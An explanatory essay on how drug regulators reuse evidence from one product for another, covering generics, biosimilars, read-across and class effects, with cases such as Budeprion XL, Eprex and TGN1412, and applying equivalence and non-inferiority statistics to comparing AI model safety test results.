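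Under the epilepsy guidance, a company can apply all its adult evidence of effectiveness to children, but the FDA still asks for a study of pharmacokinetics and tolerability in patients from one month to 16 years old. It also generally wants at least 100 children to take the drug at the proposed doses for six months or more. That study needs no control group. If a child has a severe or serious side effect, doctors should measure the drug in the child's blood to help show whether an unusually high exposure was the cause.

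Lamotrigine, one of the eight drugs in the FDA's analysis, shows what could go wrong without such data. Its effect on seizures carries over from adults to children, but its US label warns that serious rashes, including Stevens-Johnson syndrome, affect 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of children and 0.08 to 0.3 per cent of adults. A hundred children would be too few to detect this risk reliably, because even at a rate of 0.8 per cent there is a 45 per cent chance that none of them would develop a serious rash.

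## The same drug in a new formulation or from a new process

A generic copy of a drug is a new product for the same patients. It contains the same active substance as the original, but the company making it chooses its own inactive ingredients and makes its own tablets. The company doesn't have to repeat the trials that showed the drug works. FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence* explained in 2008 that American law instead requires the generic to match the original in active ingredient, dosage form, route of administration and labelling, and to be bioequivalent to it. Bioequivalence means that the body absorbs the drug from both products at much the same rate and to much the same extent.

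Most tablets act only through the drug they put into the blood, so if the same molecule arrives there in the same amount at the same speed, it should have the same effects whichever tablet it came from. Unlike a company extrapolating from adults to children, a generic company doesn't have to show that its patients respond to a given concentration as the original drug's patients did, because they are the same kind of patients.

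Makers of original drugs use the same argument. In 1985 the FDA approved the antidepressant bupropion as Wellbutrin, a tablet that patients took three times a day. It approved a twice-daily version in 1996 and the once-daily Wellbutrin XL in 2003 without requiring new trials of effectiveness, because they produced similar blood levels. Bupropion takes weeks to work, and much of its effect comes from long-lasting substances that the body makes from it, so the FDA had reason to think that the exact timing of each dose mattered little.

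### How a bioequivalence study works

The usual design is a crossover study, in which each volunteer takes both products in random order. The international rules for ordinary tablets and capsules are in ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (M13A, 2024). The volunteers are normally healthy, and at least 12 must complete the study. They wait at least five half-lives between doses. A half-life is the time the blood level takes to fall by half, so at most about 3 per cent of the first dose remains when they take the second.

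Researchers draw blood at intervals after each dose and plot the concentration over time. From each curve they take the peak concentration, or Cmax, which mainly reflects how fast the drug is absorbed, and the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures total exposure. For a single dose,

AUC = F × D / CL

where D is now the single dose, and F and CL are again the share that reaches the blood and the clearance. Clearance can vary severalfold between people but changes little in one person over a few weeks. When the same person takes the same dose of both products, D and CL cancel out, and the ratio of the two AUCs equals the ratio of the two values of F. The comparison therefore isolates the tablets, and a few dozen volunteers are often enough.

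To pass, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the generic's average, as a percentage of the original's, must lie between 80 and 125 for both measures. The FDA published these results for Budeprion XL, a generic of Wellbutrin XL that Impax made and Teva sold, at the 150 mg strength:

| Generic as a percentage of the original (90% confidence interval) | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
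| Total exposure (AUC) | 98 (91.9 to 104.4) | 108 (101.4 to 115.4) |
| Peak concentration (Cmax) | 89 (80.3 to 98.2) | 110 (103.2 to 118.0) |

The generic passed on all four comparisons, though only narrowly on the fasting peak. The generic peaked two to three hours after the dose, while Wellbutrin XL peaked after five to six. The FDA sets no limit on that difference and didn't consider it clinically significant.

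A gap of 10 or 15 per cent may be harmless for most drugs but dangerous for a few. Tacrolimus, which stops transplant patients from rejecting their new organ, has a narrow safe range. Too little risks losing the organ, and too much can damage the kidneys. European regulators therefore require its AUC interval to lie between 90 and 111 per cent. The FDA's usual method for such drugs is to give volunteers each product twice, measure how much the original varies between doses in the same person, and set tighter limits the less it varies. ICH has not yet harmonised the two approaches. FDA slides give June 2027 as the estimated date for a public-comment draft of ICH's next guideline, M13C.

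### When tests in a flask are enough

Sometimes a company can skip even the crossover study. Under ICH's *Biopharmaceutics Classification System-Based Biowaivers* (2019), known as M9, it can rely on laboratory tests of how fast the tablets dissolve. M9 sorts drugs into four classes by whether they dissolve easily and whether they pass easily through the gut wall. The study can be waived for Class I drugs, which do both, and Class III drugs, which do only the first. EMA's *ICH M9 on biopharmaceutics classification system based biowaivers* notes that not all regulators had accepted waivers for these classes.

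If a tablet dissolves completely in the stomach within minutes, the gut receives a solution, and the tablet that produced it should no longer matter. M9 counts a drug as highly soluble if its highest single dose dissolves in 250 millilitres of liquid, about a glass of water, across the range of acidity found in the stomach and upper gut. A Class I tablet must then release at least 85 per cent of its drug within 30 minutes. If either product takes longer than 15 minutes to do so, the company must also compare the two dissolution curves, usually with the score

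f2 = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + d²))

where d² is the average squared difference between the curves, in percentage points of drug dissolved. Identical curves score 100. A typical gap of 10 points gives almost exactly 50, which is the pass mark.

Class III drugs face stricter conditions because inactive ingredients can affect how much of a poorly absorbed drug gets through the gut wall. Both products must release 85 per cent of the drug within 15 minutes, and their inactive ingredients must be nearly the same. ICH excludes drugs with a narrow range of safe doses from these waivers.

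The other common waiver covers different strengths of one product. A company that has tested one strength in people may be able to argue that the others will behave the same way, because they contain the same ingredients in the same proportions and dissolve similarly. ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), known as M13B and adopted in August, sets common conditions for this waiver. Certara (2026), which sells software for analysing such studies, says the strength tested in people is generally the highest. Neither M9 nor M13B covers extended-release tablets such as Wellbutrin XL, whose construction makes them release the drug slowly over many hours.

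### Bupropion: a waiver that failed

The FDA had its own waiver for those tablets. Under its *Draft Guidance on Bupropion Hydrochloride*, a company tested the 150 mg tablet in healthy volunteers, once fasting and once after a meal. It could then skip the 300 mg study if the 150 mg results were acceptable, the two strengths contained their ingredients in similar proportions, and both dissolved acceptably in the laboratory. The FDA extrapolated from the smaller dose to the larger one because bupropion can cause seizures at higher doses, and it was worried about giving 300 mg to healthy people.

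The FDA approved Budeprion XL 300 mg on this basis in December 2006. In the first half of 2007, the agency received 85 reports of problems after patients switched to it from Wellbutrin XL, and 78 of them described a loss of antidepressant effect. More than half of the patients who switched back reported improvement.

In its 2008 review, the FDA attributed the complaints to the disease. In earlier trials, 5 to 8 per cent of patients had relapsed within about a month while still taking an effective antidepressant. At that rate, 500 to 800 of every 10,000 patients who changed tablets would get worse even if the tablets were identical, and hundreds of thousands had changed. This was a good reason not to treat 85 complaints as proof of a faulty product. But a faulty product would also have produced complaints, so the relapse rate could not show that the tablets were equivalent. The FDA nevertheless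 concluded that it would be incorrect to blame the switch. The bioequivalence data behind that conclusion all came from the 150 mg tablet, and the FDA simply stated that it didn't expect the 300 mg tablet to behave differently.

Direct evidence took four more years. FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) recounts that the agency asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablet in people who had complained about it, but the companies gave up in late 2011 because they could not recruit enough of them. The FDA had decided in 2010 to pay for its own study, in 24 healthy volunteers. In August 2012, the results showed that Budeprion XL 300 mg did not release bupropion into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as Wellbutrin XL 300 mg. The following month the FDA asked Impax to withdraw the 300 mg tablet, while the 150 mg tablet stayed on the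 market. Psychiatric News' *FDA Revokes Approval of 300 mg Generic Bupropion* (2012) quotes the agency's admission that a less cautious approach "could have brought the data to light earlier".

The study doesn't prove that the tablet caused the relapses reported in 2007. The disease itself may have caused many of them. The FDA said only that the drug might not work as well as it should in some patients.

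The FDA had approved four other 300 mg generics by the same route. It suspected that the fault was specific to Impax's formulation, but asked the other manufacturers to test theirs directly. Three passed, but Watson's failed, and the company withdrew it in October 2013. The extrapolation from 150 mg was therefore wrong for two of the five products. *In Response to Bioequivalence Concerns, FDA Reissues Standards for Popular Antidepressant* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that since March 2013 the FDA has no longer accepted tests of a lower strength of bupropion as the basis for approving a higher one.

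The trouble probably came from how the tablets released the drug. According to The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2012), Wellbutrin XL releases bupropion through a membrane, while Budeprion XL used a matrix, a solid mass from which the drug seeps out, and released more of it in the first four hours. A tablet twice as heavy, with the same shape and ingredients, has only about 1.6 times the surface, so a matrix tablet need not release its drug in the same pattern at both strengths. It is less clear whether this effect caused the problem here. The FDA set out to find the cause in 2013, but Gaffney (2013) points out in *Second Generic Version of Popular Antidepressant to be Pulled from Market* that the tablets would be hard to study because they were no longer made.

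In hindsight, the 150 mg data gave reason to doubt that a match at that strength would hold at another. The generic peaked about three hours earlier than the original, and its peak was lower in fasting volunteers but higher in those who had eaten. Each result was within the rules, but together they suggested that the two tablets worked differently in the gut.

### Why the reference stays fixed

Each generic company compares its product with the original, which the FDA calls the reference listed drug, and not with other generics. This is because the original is normally the only product with full clinical trials behind it.

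A fixed reference also stops small differences from accumulating. If companies could compare each new generic with the one before it, and each delivered 92 per cent as much drug as the last, every generic could pass. But the fifth would deliver only 66 per cent (0.92⁵) of the original amount. An AI developer that compared each release only with the previous one would risk the same kind of drift.

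Two generics can still differ from each other by more than either differs from the original. If one delivers 92 per cent of the original's exposure and another 108 per cent, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 17 per cent more drug, and no regulator has required anyone to compare the two. Most generics are closer than that. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* retested three generics of each of 14 drugs against the original. All 42 passed on total exposure and 38 passed on peak concentration. The other four missed narrowly, but the study didn't show that any of them was outside the limits, because a confidence interval can also cross a limit when a study has too few volunteers.

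Extended-release products are harder to match. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* estimated the differences between generics of the same drug. For extended-release venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the interval for peak concentration went beyond even a widened range of 75 to 133 per cent in seven comparisons. Some generics of tacrolimus slightly exceeded the drug's tight limits when compared with each other. According to the study, this should not harm patients, because doctors adjust each patient's dose anyway.

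The bupropion generics that passed the 2013 tests did well in a stricter trial. *Bioequivalence and Therapeutic Equivalence of Generic and Brand Bupropion in Adults* (Kharasch, Neiner and colleagues, 2019) reports that 70 patients whose depression was in stable remission took the brand and three generics, each at 300 mg for six weeks. The capsules looked alike, and nobody told the patients when they were switching. The researchers found no differences among the four products in blood levels, symptoms or side effects. In this trial, the generics that matched the brand's blood levels also matched its effects. Budeprion had failed because the FDA assumed its blood levels matched the brand's at 300 mg without measuring them.

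### Biological medicines and comparability

Bupropion is a small molecule, so chemists can establish its exact structure and check that a generic contains the same molecule. Most biological medicines are large proteins produced in living cells. The cells attach sugars to the protein in varying patterns, and some copies fold wrongly or clump together, so even a single batch is a mixture of slightly different molecules. Laboratory tests can describe the mixture in great detail but may miss differences that matter to a patient, so manufacturers also rely on making the medicine the same way every time.

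Manufacturers of biological drugs sometimes have to change their process, for example to move to a bigger factory or replace an ingredient. ICH's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2006), known as Q5E, covers changes by a single manufacturer, which can test the old and new products side by side and knows the history of both. The two products must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about the product to predict that any remaining differences will not harm safety or effectiveness.

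The manufacturer first identifies which process steps the change could affect and which properties of the product might alter as a result. It then compares those properties in batches made before and after the change, including how the product ages in storage, since a difference may not show in fresh material. Passing the tests in the existing quality specification is not always enough, because the manufacturer chose them for routine checks on the old process, and they may not detect an impurity that the new process introduces.

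If the laboratory results show high similarity, and the manufacturer can justify any differences as harmless, the products are comparable and the manufacturer doesn't need to run a trial. If the tests are inconclusive, or reveal a difference that might be harmful, the manufacturer does further work, which can include studies in animals or patients. The amount of work depends on the size of the difference, what the manufacturer knows about how the altered property affects patients, how narrow the drug's safe range is, and how likely the product is to provoke an immune reaction. If the products are not highly similar, they aren't comparable, and the manufacturer can't use comparability to rely on the old product's clinical record.

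Unlike a generic company, a manufacturer under Q5E compares its new product with the version just before the change. The reference can therefore shift with every change, and small differences can add up unless the manufacturer also compares the new product with older batches, ideally those used in the original trials.

### Eprex: a new stabiliser and a rare immune reaction

Epoetin is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. Many patients with kidney disease need it because their kidneys make too little of the hormone. Johnson & Johnson sold one version, Eprex, outside the United States. In 1998 it reformulated Eprex, replacing the stabilizer human serum albumin, a blood protein, with glycine and the synthetic detergent polysorbate 80. The change was meant to make Eprex safer by removing a product of human blood, and the active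 protein stayed the same.

Over the next few years doctors noticed more cases of pure red cell aplasia, in which the marrow almost stops making red cells. The patients had produced antibodies against the injected epoetin that also neutralised their own erythropoietin, so many came to depend on blood transfusions. Investigators later counted 191 cases that began between January 1998 and April 2004. Of these, 175 were in patients taking Eprex, 11 in patients taking the rival NeoRecormon, and 5 in patients taking Epogen, the American version of epoetin alfa, which still contained albumin. In December 2002 European authorities withdrew permission to inject Eprex under the skin, the route most strongly associated with the cases.

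As with carbamazepine, a clinical trial would probably have missed the problem. The investigators estimated the rate at about 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, so by the 3/*n* rule a trial would have needed roughly 17,000 patient-years to be reasonably sure of seeing one case. The crossover study used for generics would have been no better, because it measures how much drug reaches the blood after one dose, and these antibodies usually took months of treatment to appear.

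According to Johnson & Johnson, polysorbate 80 drew organic compounds out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and these compounds provoked the immune system. Boven and colleagues (2005), in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, call this the most probable cause. Pink Sheet's *J&J Puts A Cork In Eprex Problem* reports that the company switched to Teflon-coated stoppers in early 2003 and saw the drop in cases since then as a sign that it had found the source.

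That fall is weak evidence, because the new stoppers arrived within months of the ban on injections under the skin, and clinics were also becoming more careful about keeping Eprex cold. Any of these three changes could have reduced the number of cases. Other researchers suspected that polysorbate itself had changed how epoetin appears to the immune system, or that poor storage had made the protein clump. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (2013), in *Increase in antibody-mediated Pure Red Cell Aplasia (PRCA) cases*, reported an unexpected new rise in cases among patients who injected Eprex under the skin in 2012 and 2013, a decade after the change of stoppers. The stoppers may well have caused most of the original outbreak, but they can't easily explain these later cases.

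If the company's explanation is right, the harmful substance came from the packaging, and only in combination with the new detergent. A test of the protein alone would have missed it. Analysts could have found the leached compounds if they had looked, but they would still have had to guess that such small traces could set off an immune reaction to the drug.

### Products known by structure and products known by process

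The rules differ between generics and biological medicines because manufacturers know different things about them. With a small molecule in an ordinary tablet, a company can identify the substance completely and measure its concentration in the blood, which is the only other thing that should matter, so it doesn't need to know how the original manufacturer made the drug. With a biological medicine, part of the evidence for safety is that the manufacturer made the new batch the same way as the batches patients have already taken. Changing the process weakens that evidence even if every test result stays the same, so monitoring patients afterwards becomes more important.

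Knowing the molecule is not enough, however. Bupropion's structure was known, but the tablet's behaviour in the gut depended on how the company had made it, and the dissolution tests did not capture that. Before relying on measurements alone, a regulator needs good reason to think they cover everything that could change the drug's effect.

In one respect, a fine-tuned AI model looks more like a biological medicine from an altered process than like a generic tablet. Its developer can't reliably work out from the weights how the model will behave, so the developer relies on tests and on knowing how it trained the model. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can read and copy every weight exactly, which no manufacturer can do with a protein.

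## From one compound to another

Regulators can rely on the original drug's trials when they assess a generic tablet because both put the same molecule into the blood. A new compound is a different molecule, and even a small chemical change can alter which proteins a drug binds to, how the body breaks it down and how long it stays there. Regulators still accept some evidence from one compound in support of another, and their rules for doing so are the closest counterpart in drug regulation to reusing a safety case for a successor AI model.

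### Borrowing findings about a related drug

Section 505(b)(2) of the US drug law, added in 1984, created a type of application between the full one for a new drug and the abbreviated one for a generic. The company submits full reports on safety and effectiveness, but some of them come from studies that others ran and that it has no rights to. It can rely on published research or on the FDA's earlier finding that an approved drug is safe and effective. FDA's *Applications Covered by Section 505(b)(2)* (1999) calls it wasteful to repeat studies "to demonstrate what is already known about a drug".

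Many of these applications are for modest changes, such as a skin patch in place of a tablet. Others alter the active substance, for example by using a different salt of the old drug, one of its two mirror-image forms, or a prodrug of it. According to the 1999 document, even data on a different drug with similar effects could sometimes be critical to approving a new molecule.

Under FDA's *Determining Whether to Submit an ANDA or a 505(b)(2) Application* (2026), a revised draft from August, a company can rely on the finding for an approved drug only as far as the two products share characteristics, such as active ingredient, strength, route of administration or use. The company has to build a "scientific bridge" to every approved drug it relies on, for example by comparing how much of each product reaches the blood. It must also supply enough data to support any differences between the products.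 The standard for approval is the same as for a drug the company tested entirely itself.

The FDA approved deutetrabenazine in 2017 based partly on evidence from another drug, tetrabenazine, which treats the involuntary movements of Huntington's disease. Deutetrabenazine is a version of tetrabenazine with six hydrogen atoms replaced by a heavier form of hydrogen that slows its breakdown. To bridge the two drugs, the company compared blood levels of the active substances that the body makes from each. It still ran a placebo-controlled trial in 90 patients, whose movement scores improved by 4.4 points on deutetrabenazine and 1.9 on placebo. But according to the original label, nobody had tested deutetrabenazine itself for cancer in animals, and the label cited a mouse study of tetrabenazine instead.

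### Biosimilars

A biosimilar is a near-copy of a biological medicine, made by a different manufacturer. Its maker follows much the same logic as a company that has changed its own process, but without knowing how the original manufacturer makes the drug. So it has to buy batches of the original, measure them, and design a process that reproduces what it finds.

EMA's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026) sets out the comparison. The company lists the protein's properties, ranks them by how much they could matter to patients, and usually tests at least six batches of its own product against ten or more of the original. For each measurable property it typically sets a similarity range of

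mean ± x × SD

where the mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the original's batches, and x is smaller for more critical properties. The choice of x matters a good deal. If results follow a bell curve and x is 2, a perfect copy still has about a one-in-four chance that at least one of its six batches falls outside the range. If x is 3, the chance is under 2 per cent, but a product that really does differ will also pass more easily.

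The two proteins must have the same sequence of amino acids. Small differences in the attached sugars may be acceptable if the company can show they are harmless. A company that finds a substantial difference in quality can't justify it with a clinical trial and should change its manufacturing process. The company also needs to study blood levels of the drug in people, where these can be measured, and should normally use the same study to collect data on side effects and on antibodies against the drug.

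Once the regulator accepts that the products match, it can approve the biosimilar for diseases in which it hasn't been tested. The company has to justify each disease, mainly by showing that the drug works the same way in it and that nothing about those patients is likely to produce different blood levels, immune reactions or side effects. *FDA Approves Aflibercept-Cyyn, Interchangeable Biosimilar to Eylea* (Atta, 2026) reports that Alvotech compared its copy of the eye drug aflibercept with the original in 413 patients with wet macular degeneration, and that the FDA approved it for that disease and three others. In all four, the drug works by blocking a protein that makes blood vessels grow and leak.

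Regulators don't always agree about such extrapolation. The first biosimilar of infliximab, an anti-inflammatory antibody, was tested in patients with two joint diseases. European regulators approved it in 2013 for bowel diseases as well, but Health Canada refused to do so in 2014. Laboratory tests had found a difference in the antibody's sugars that affected how well it recruits cells to kill other cells, and this might have mattered more in the bowel than in the joints. Health Canada approved the biosimilar for bowel diseases in 2016. A trial published in 2019 randomised 220 patients with Crohn's disease, and 69 per cent responded to the biosimilar within six weeks, against 74 per cent for the original. This supports the European decision only weakly, because the results were also compatible with a response rate 17 percentage points lower on the biosimilar.

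### Dropping the effectiveness trial

That uncertainty is typical and is the main reason regulators are giving up such trials. Comparative effectiveness trials take one to three years and cost about $24 million each, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026). They are also poor at detecting differences. In the earlier example, where the usual dose is on the flat part of the effect curve, a biosimilar 20 per cent less potent than the original would produce 89 per cent of the maximum effect instead of 91. If those figures were response rates, a trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. A good potency test could detect the 20 per cent difference in potency in a few batches.

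In a draft guidance of October 2025, summarised in Akin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance With Updated Recommendations* (2025), the FDA argues that laboratory comparison is generally more sensitive than an effectiveness trial. The draft would let companies skip the trial on three conditions. Both products must come from cloned cell lines, be highly pure and be open to thorough laboratory analysis. Scientists must broadly understand how the product's measurable properties affect its effectiveness. A study comparing drug levels in people's blood must be feasible and clinically relevant. RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study* notes that drugs that act locally may still need a trial. Aflibercept, which doctors inject into the eye, is one such drug.

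The EMA's conditions are similar, but it also excludes products whose mechanism is poorly understood. The agency offers three kinds of evidence. First, since the 1990s, manufacturers of biological medicines have made major process changes, including replacing the stock of cells that produce the drug, without new effectiveness trials. Second, reviews of past biosimilar applications found that such trials generally added nothing pivotal. Third, antibody results from the smaller blood-level studies have agreed well with those from full trials.

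The second kind of evidence, a long run of trials that found no differences, shows that the trials gave regulators little information, which is enough to justify dropping them. It doesn't prove that the products were the same, because the trials may not have been sensitive enough to detect modest differences. None of this evidence covers an immune reaction as rare as the one to Eprex, which an effectiveness trial would also have missed. The EMA asks for longer studies where harmful antibodies are known to develop late, but a rare reaction would still emerge only after approval.

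The European position is final, since the EMA's committee adopted the paper on 16 March 2026. The American one still appears to be a draft in early December 2026, though the FDA has withdrawn its 2015 guidance, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study*. A second draft, from March 2026, would also cut some of the blood-level studies. An (2026), in a Korean report on the FDA's biosimilar plans, wrote in August that the agency was still moving towards requiring effectiveness trials only where there is a scientific need. Eglovitch (2026), in *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars*, reports that biosimilar makers want laboratory comparison to be the default and clearer rules on when a trial is still necessary. The association of companies that make original drugs took a different view, and both sides have money at stake.

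### Read-across in toxicology

A biosimilar is meant to be the same protein as the original. Read-across requires a larger inference, because it predicts the hazards of an untested chemical from tests on a different one with a similar structure. Chemical companies use it to avoid animal tests, and the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, allows it under certain conditions.

Under REACH, the company must explain why structural similarity should lead to the same effect, for instance because the body turns both chemicals into the same substance, or because toxicity changes steadily along a series of ever longer molecules. It must make the case separately for each hazard, since two chemicals that irritate the skin equally may differ in their effects on fertility. It always needs data on the new chemical's own identity and impurities. The European Chemicals Agency also commonly asks for bridging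 studies, its term for comparable tests on both chemicals that check whether the predicted similarity is real.

Ethylene glycol and propylene glycol show why the explanation matters. Their molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogens. The body turns some ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, into oxalic acid, which can destroy the kidneys. It turns propylene glycol, a food additive, mainly into lactic acid, which muscles produce anyway.

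Drug regulators accept predictions from chemical structure in one narrow area, impurities that might damage DNA. Under ICH's M7 guideline, a company runs two different kinds of prediction software on an impurity's structure. If neither finds a warning sign, the company doesn't have to test whether the impurity causes mutations. If the impurity does have a warning sign, but the drug has the same one in the same chemical setting and tested negative, the company can rely on the drug's result. This works because the harm has a well-understood chemical cause and researchers have tested thousands of compounds for it, neither of which is true of most drug side effects.

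### Cerivastatin: the same harm at a different rate

Doctors call an effect a class effect when all drugs with the same target share it. Statins are the standard example. They all lower blood cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver needs to make it. They can also all cause rhabdomyolysis, a rare breakdown of muscle that can lead to fatal kidney failure.

Bayer's cerivastatin lowered cholesterol as expected, and the FDA approved it in 1997 on that basis. The highest approved dose rose from 0.3 mg a day to 0.8 mg in 2000. Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001. By then the FDA knew of 31 American deaths from rhabdomyolysis among patients taking it. FDA researchers calculated a rate of 3.2 reported deaths per million prescriptions, compared with 0.2 or less for every other statin.

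The accepted explanation is that too much of the drug reached the muscles, because the higher doses were too strong or because another drug raised its level in the blood. Twelve of the 31 patients who died were also taking gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats. Gemfibrozil blocks an enzyme that breaks cerivastatin down and a protein that carries it into the liver, and in volunteers it raised exposure to cerivastatin more than fivefold on average. The interaction was only part of the problem, because even without those 12 patients the rate was 1.9 deaths per million prescriptions, about ten times that of the next-worst statin.

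The class record was enough to predict the benefit and even the kind of harm, but not how common the harm would be. E5's list of sensitive properties would not have helped much either, because cerivastatin had two main breakdown pathways and fairly high bioavailability, both reassuring by E5's criteria.

### BIA 10-2474: a harm that the rest of the class did not share

FAAH is an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Several companies developed drugs to block it, mainly to treat pain, and volunteers and patients tolerated them. Pfizer's drug blocked the enzyme almost completely but did not help patients with painful knee arthritis. So even a drug that affects its target as intended may not help patients.

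The Portuguese company Bial tested its own FAAH blocker, BIA 10-2474, in Rennes, France. Eighty-four healthy volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days, without serious harm. In January 2016 six men began taking 50 mg a day. The first fell ill on the fifth day and died a week later. All six went to hospital, where scans of several showed bleeding and other damage deep in the brain. Two of the survivors still had problems with memory or coordination when their doctors published the cases.

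A French expert committee thought it most likely that the drug had acted on something other than FAAH. By its estimate, 1.25 to 5 mg was enough to block FAAH fully. The last group took 10 to 40 times that much, so any extra effect had to come from the drug acting on something else. From about 40 mg, blood levels of the drug also rose faster than the dose. By the fifth day the last group had taken 250 mg in total, while the 20 mg group had taken 200 mg over ten days.

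In 2017 researchers compared BIA 10-2474 with Pfizer's drug in human cells. Besides FAAH, BIA 10-2474 blocked several fat-processing enzymes that Pfizer's drug did not, and it disturbed the fats in nerve cells. This fits the committee's view, but nobody has shown that blocking those enzymes caused the brain damage. The FDA reviewed the other FAAH blockers under study in the United States and concluded that the toxicity was unique to BIA 10-2474.

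### TGN1412: the same target in a different species

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a kind of immune cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases by favouring the T cells that restrain the others. No similar drug had been through human trials, so the company relied on animal tests. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks, and the part of the receptor that the antibody binds to is identical in monkeys and humans.

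On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London each received 0.1 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the dose given to monkeys. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had the drug in their blood before the first reaction appeared, roughly an hour later. Their immune systems released a flood of inflammatory proteins, and each man had several organs fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

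Scientists at Britain's biological standards institute later found the likely reason. Certain memory T cells carry CD28 in humans but lose it in the monkeys that TeGenero had used. The antibody therefore activated a large population of highly reactive cells in humans that it could not activate in the monkeys. Laboratory tests on human cells before the trial had also failed to reveal the danger, because the antibody was dissolved in the fluid. When researchers fixed it to a surface, the cells reacted strongly.

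European guidance from 2007 tells companies choosing a first dose of a high-risk drug to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect, as well as the largest dose that animals tolerate. A Russian company later restarted trials of the same antibody at a thousandth of the London dose, and volunteers tolerated it.

### What a shared target predicts

A drug's target is a reasonable guide to its intended effect, because companies choose the target to produce that effect and can measure whether the drug reaches it. Side effects depend on what else the drug acts on and how much of it reaches each tissue, and both can differ between two drugs with the same target. Cerivastatin differed from other statins mainly in how much of it reached the muscles, and BIA 10-2474 probably differed from other FAAH blockers in what else it acted on.

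TGN1412 fits this pattern less well, because it caused harm through its intended target. The receptor was the same in both species, but the cells carrying it differed. So even the intended effect transfers only if the system around the target is also similar, which is harder to check than the target itself.

Regulators have adapted by readily assuming that a harm found in one drug may occur in its relatives, while rarely accepting one drug's clean record as proof that another is safe. Deutetrabenazine's label, for example, repeats tetrabenazine's warning about depression and suicide. In 2008 the FDA pooled 199 trials of 11 epilepsy drugs and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 0.43 per cent of patients on the drugs and 0.24 per cent of those on placebo. It then required a warning on all epilepsy drugs, including those it had not analysed. This policy will put warnings on some drugs that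 don't need them, but that usually does less damage than omitting a warning that is needed.

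## How much old evidence should count

A regulator that accepts evidence from an old product in support of a new one still has to decide how similar the two must be and how much weight to give the old results relative to the new ones. Statisticians have methods for both decisions. These work on counts of failures, so a developer can apply the same methods to AI models unchanged, but AI tests often violate their assumptions.

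### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose a developer sends 500 harmful requests to model A and 500 to its successor B. A complies with 5 of them (1.0 per cent) and B with 6 (1.2 per cent). If the models were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 76 per cent of the time, so the developer applies the usual statistical test and reports no significant difference. But the results are also consistent with B complying 1.3 percentage points more often than A, which would more than double the rate.

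The fewer prompts a developer tests, the more likely it is to find "no difference", so a rule that accepted this finding would reward the laziest testing. *General Guidances*, which reprints FDA rules on generics, calls the usual method "not appropriate to assess bioequivalence". The agency uses two one-sided tests instead, a procedure that *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* credits to the FDA statistician Schuirmann. It assumes that the products differ too much and makes the company disprove it. If R is the ratio of the generic's average exposure to the original's, the company has to reject both

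R ≤ 0.80 and R ≥ 1.25

at the 5 per cent level. This is equivalent to the 80-to-125 rule for generics, because a 90 per cent confidence interval leaves out 5 per cent at each end. The limits look lopsided because analysts work with logarithms. On that scale 0.80 and 1.25 are equally far from 1, since 1.25 is 1/0.80.

The 150 mg Budeprion tablet shows how far the two kinds of test can disagree. Its interval for peak concentration in fasting volunteers ran from 80.3 to 98.2 per cent of the original's. The interval excludes 100, so there was probably a real difference, but the tablet passed because the difference was within the limits. Under this procedure, having less data makes it harder for a company to pass. With half as many volunteers and the same average, the interval would have been about 1.4 times as wide and reached down to 77, so the tablet would have failed.

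*Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* points out that the procedure compares only averages. Two AI models given the same 10,000 harmful requests could each comply with 100 of them and have no failures in common.

### Non-inferiority and the margin

Nobody minds if B turns out safer than A, so the developer needs only one of the two tests. A non-inferiority test checks that a new product is not worse than the reference by more than a margin, *m*, fixed in advance. Write *a* and *b* for the rates at which A and B complied in testing, with *n* separate prompts for each. The developer passes at the 5 per cent level if the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the difference is below the margin:

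(b − a) + 1.645 × √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / n] < m

Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points and the models comply with 1.0 and 1.2 per cent of prompts, however many the developer uses.

| Prompts per model | Harmful answers, A and B | Chance of so large a gap if the models were equal | Upper bound on the difference (points) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 and 6 | 76% | 1.29 | No |
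| 5,000 | 50 and 60 | 34% | 0.54 | No |
| 10,000 | 100 and 120 | 18% | 0.44 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 400 and 480 | 0.7% | 0.32 | Yes |

With 5,000 prompts, B would fail even though the developer could truthfully report no significant difference from A. With 40,000 prompts, B would pass despite testing clearly worse than A.

A developer planning such a test should allow for chance variation in the observed gap from one test to the next. If the true rates are 1.0 and 1.2 per cent, B would pass only about 65 per cent of the time with 10,000 prompts. It would need about 15,000 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

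Sending the same prompts to both models can reduce the number of prompts needed, just as a crossover study can use fewer volunteers by giving each of them both tablets. Suppose both models get the same 5,000 prompts, and both give harmful answers to 40 of them, A alone to 10, and B alone to 20. The upper bound then falls from 0.54 to 0.38 points, and B passes with 5,000 prompts after all.

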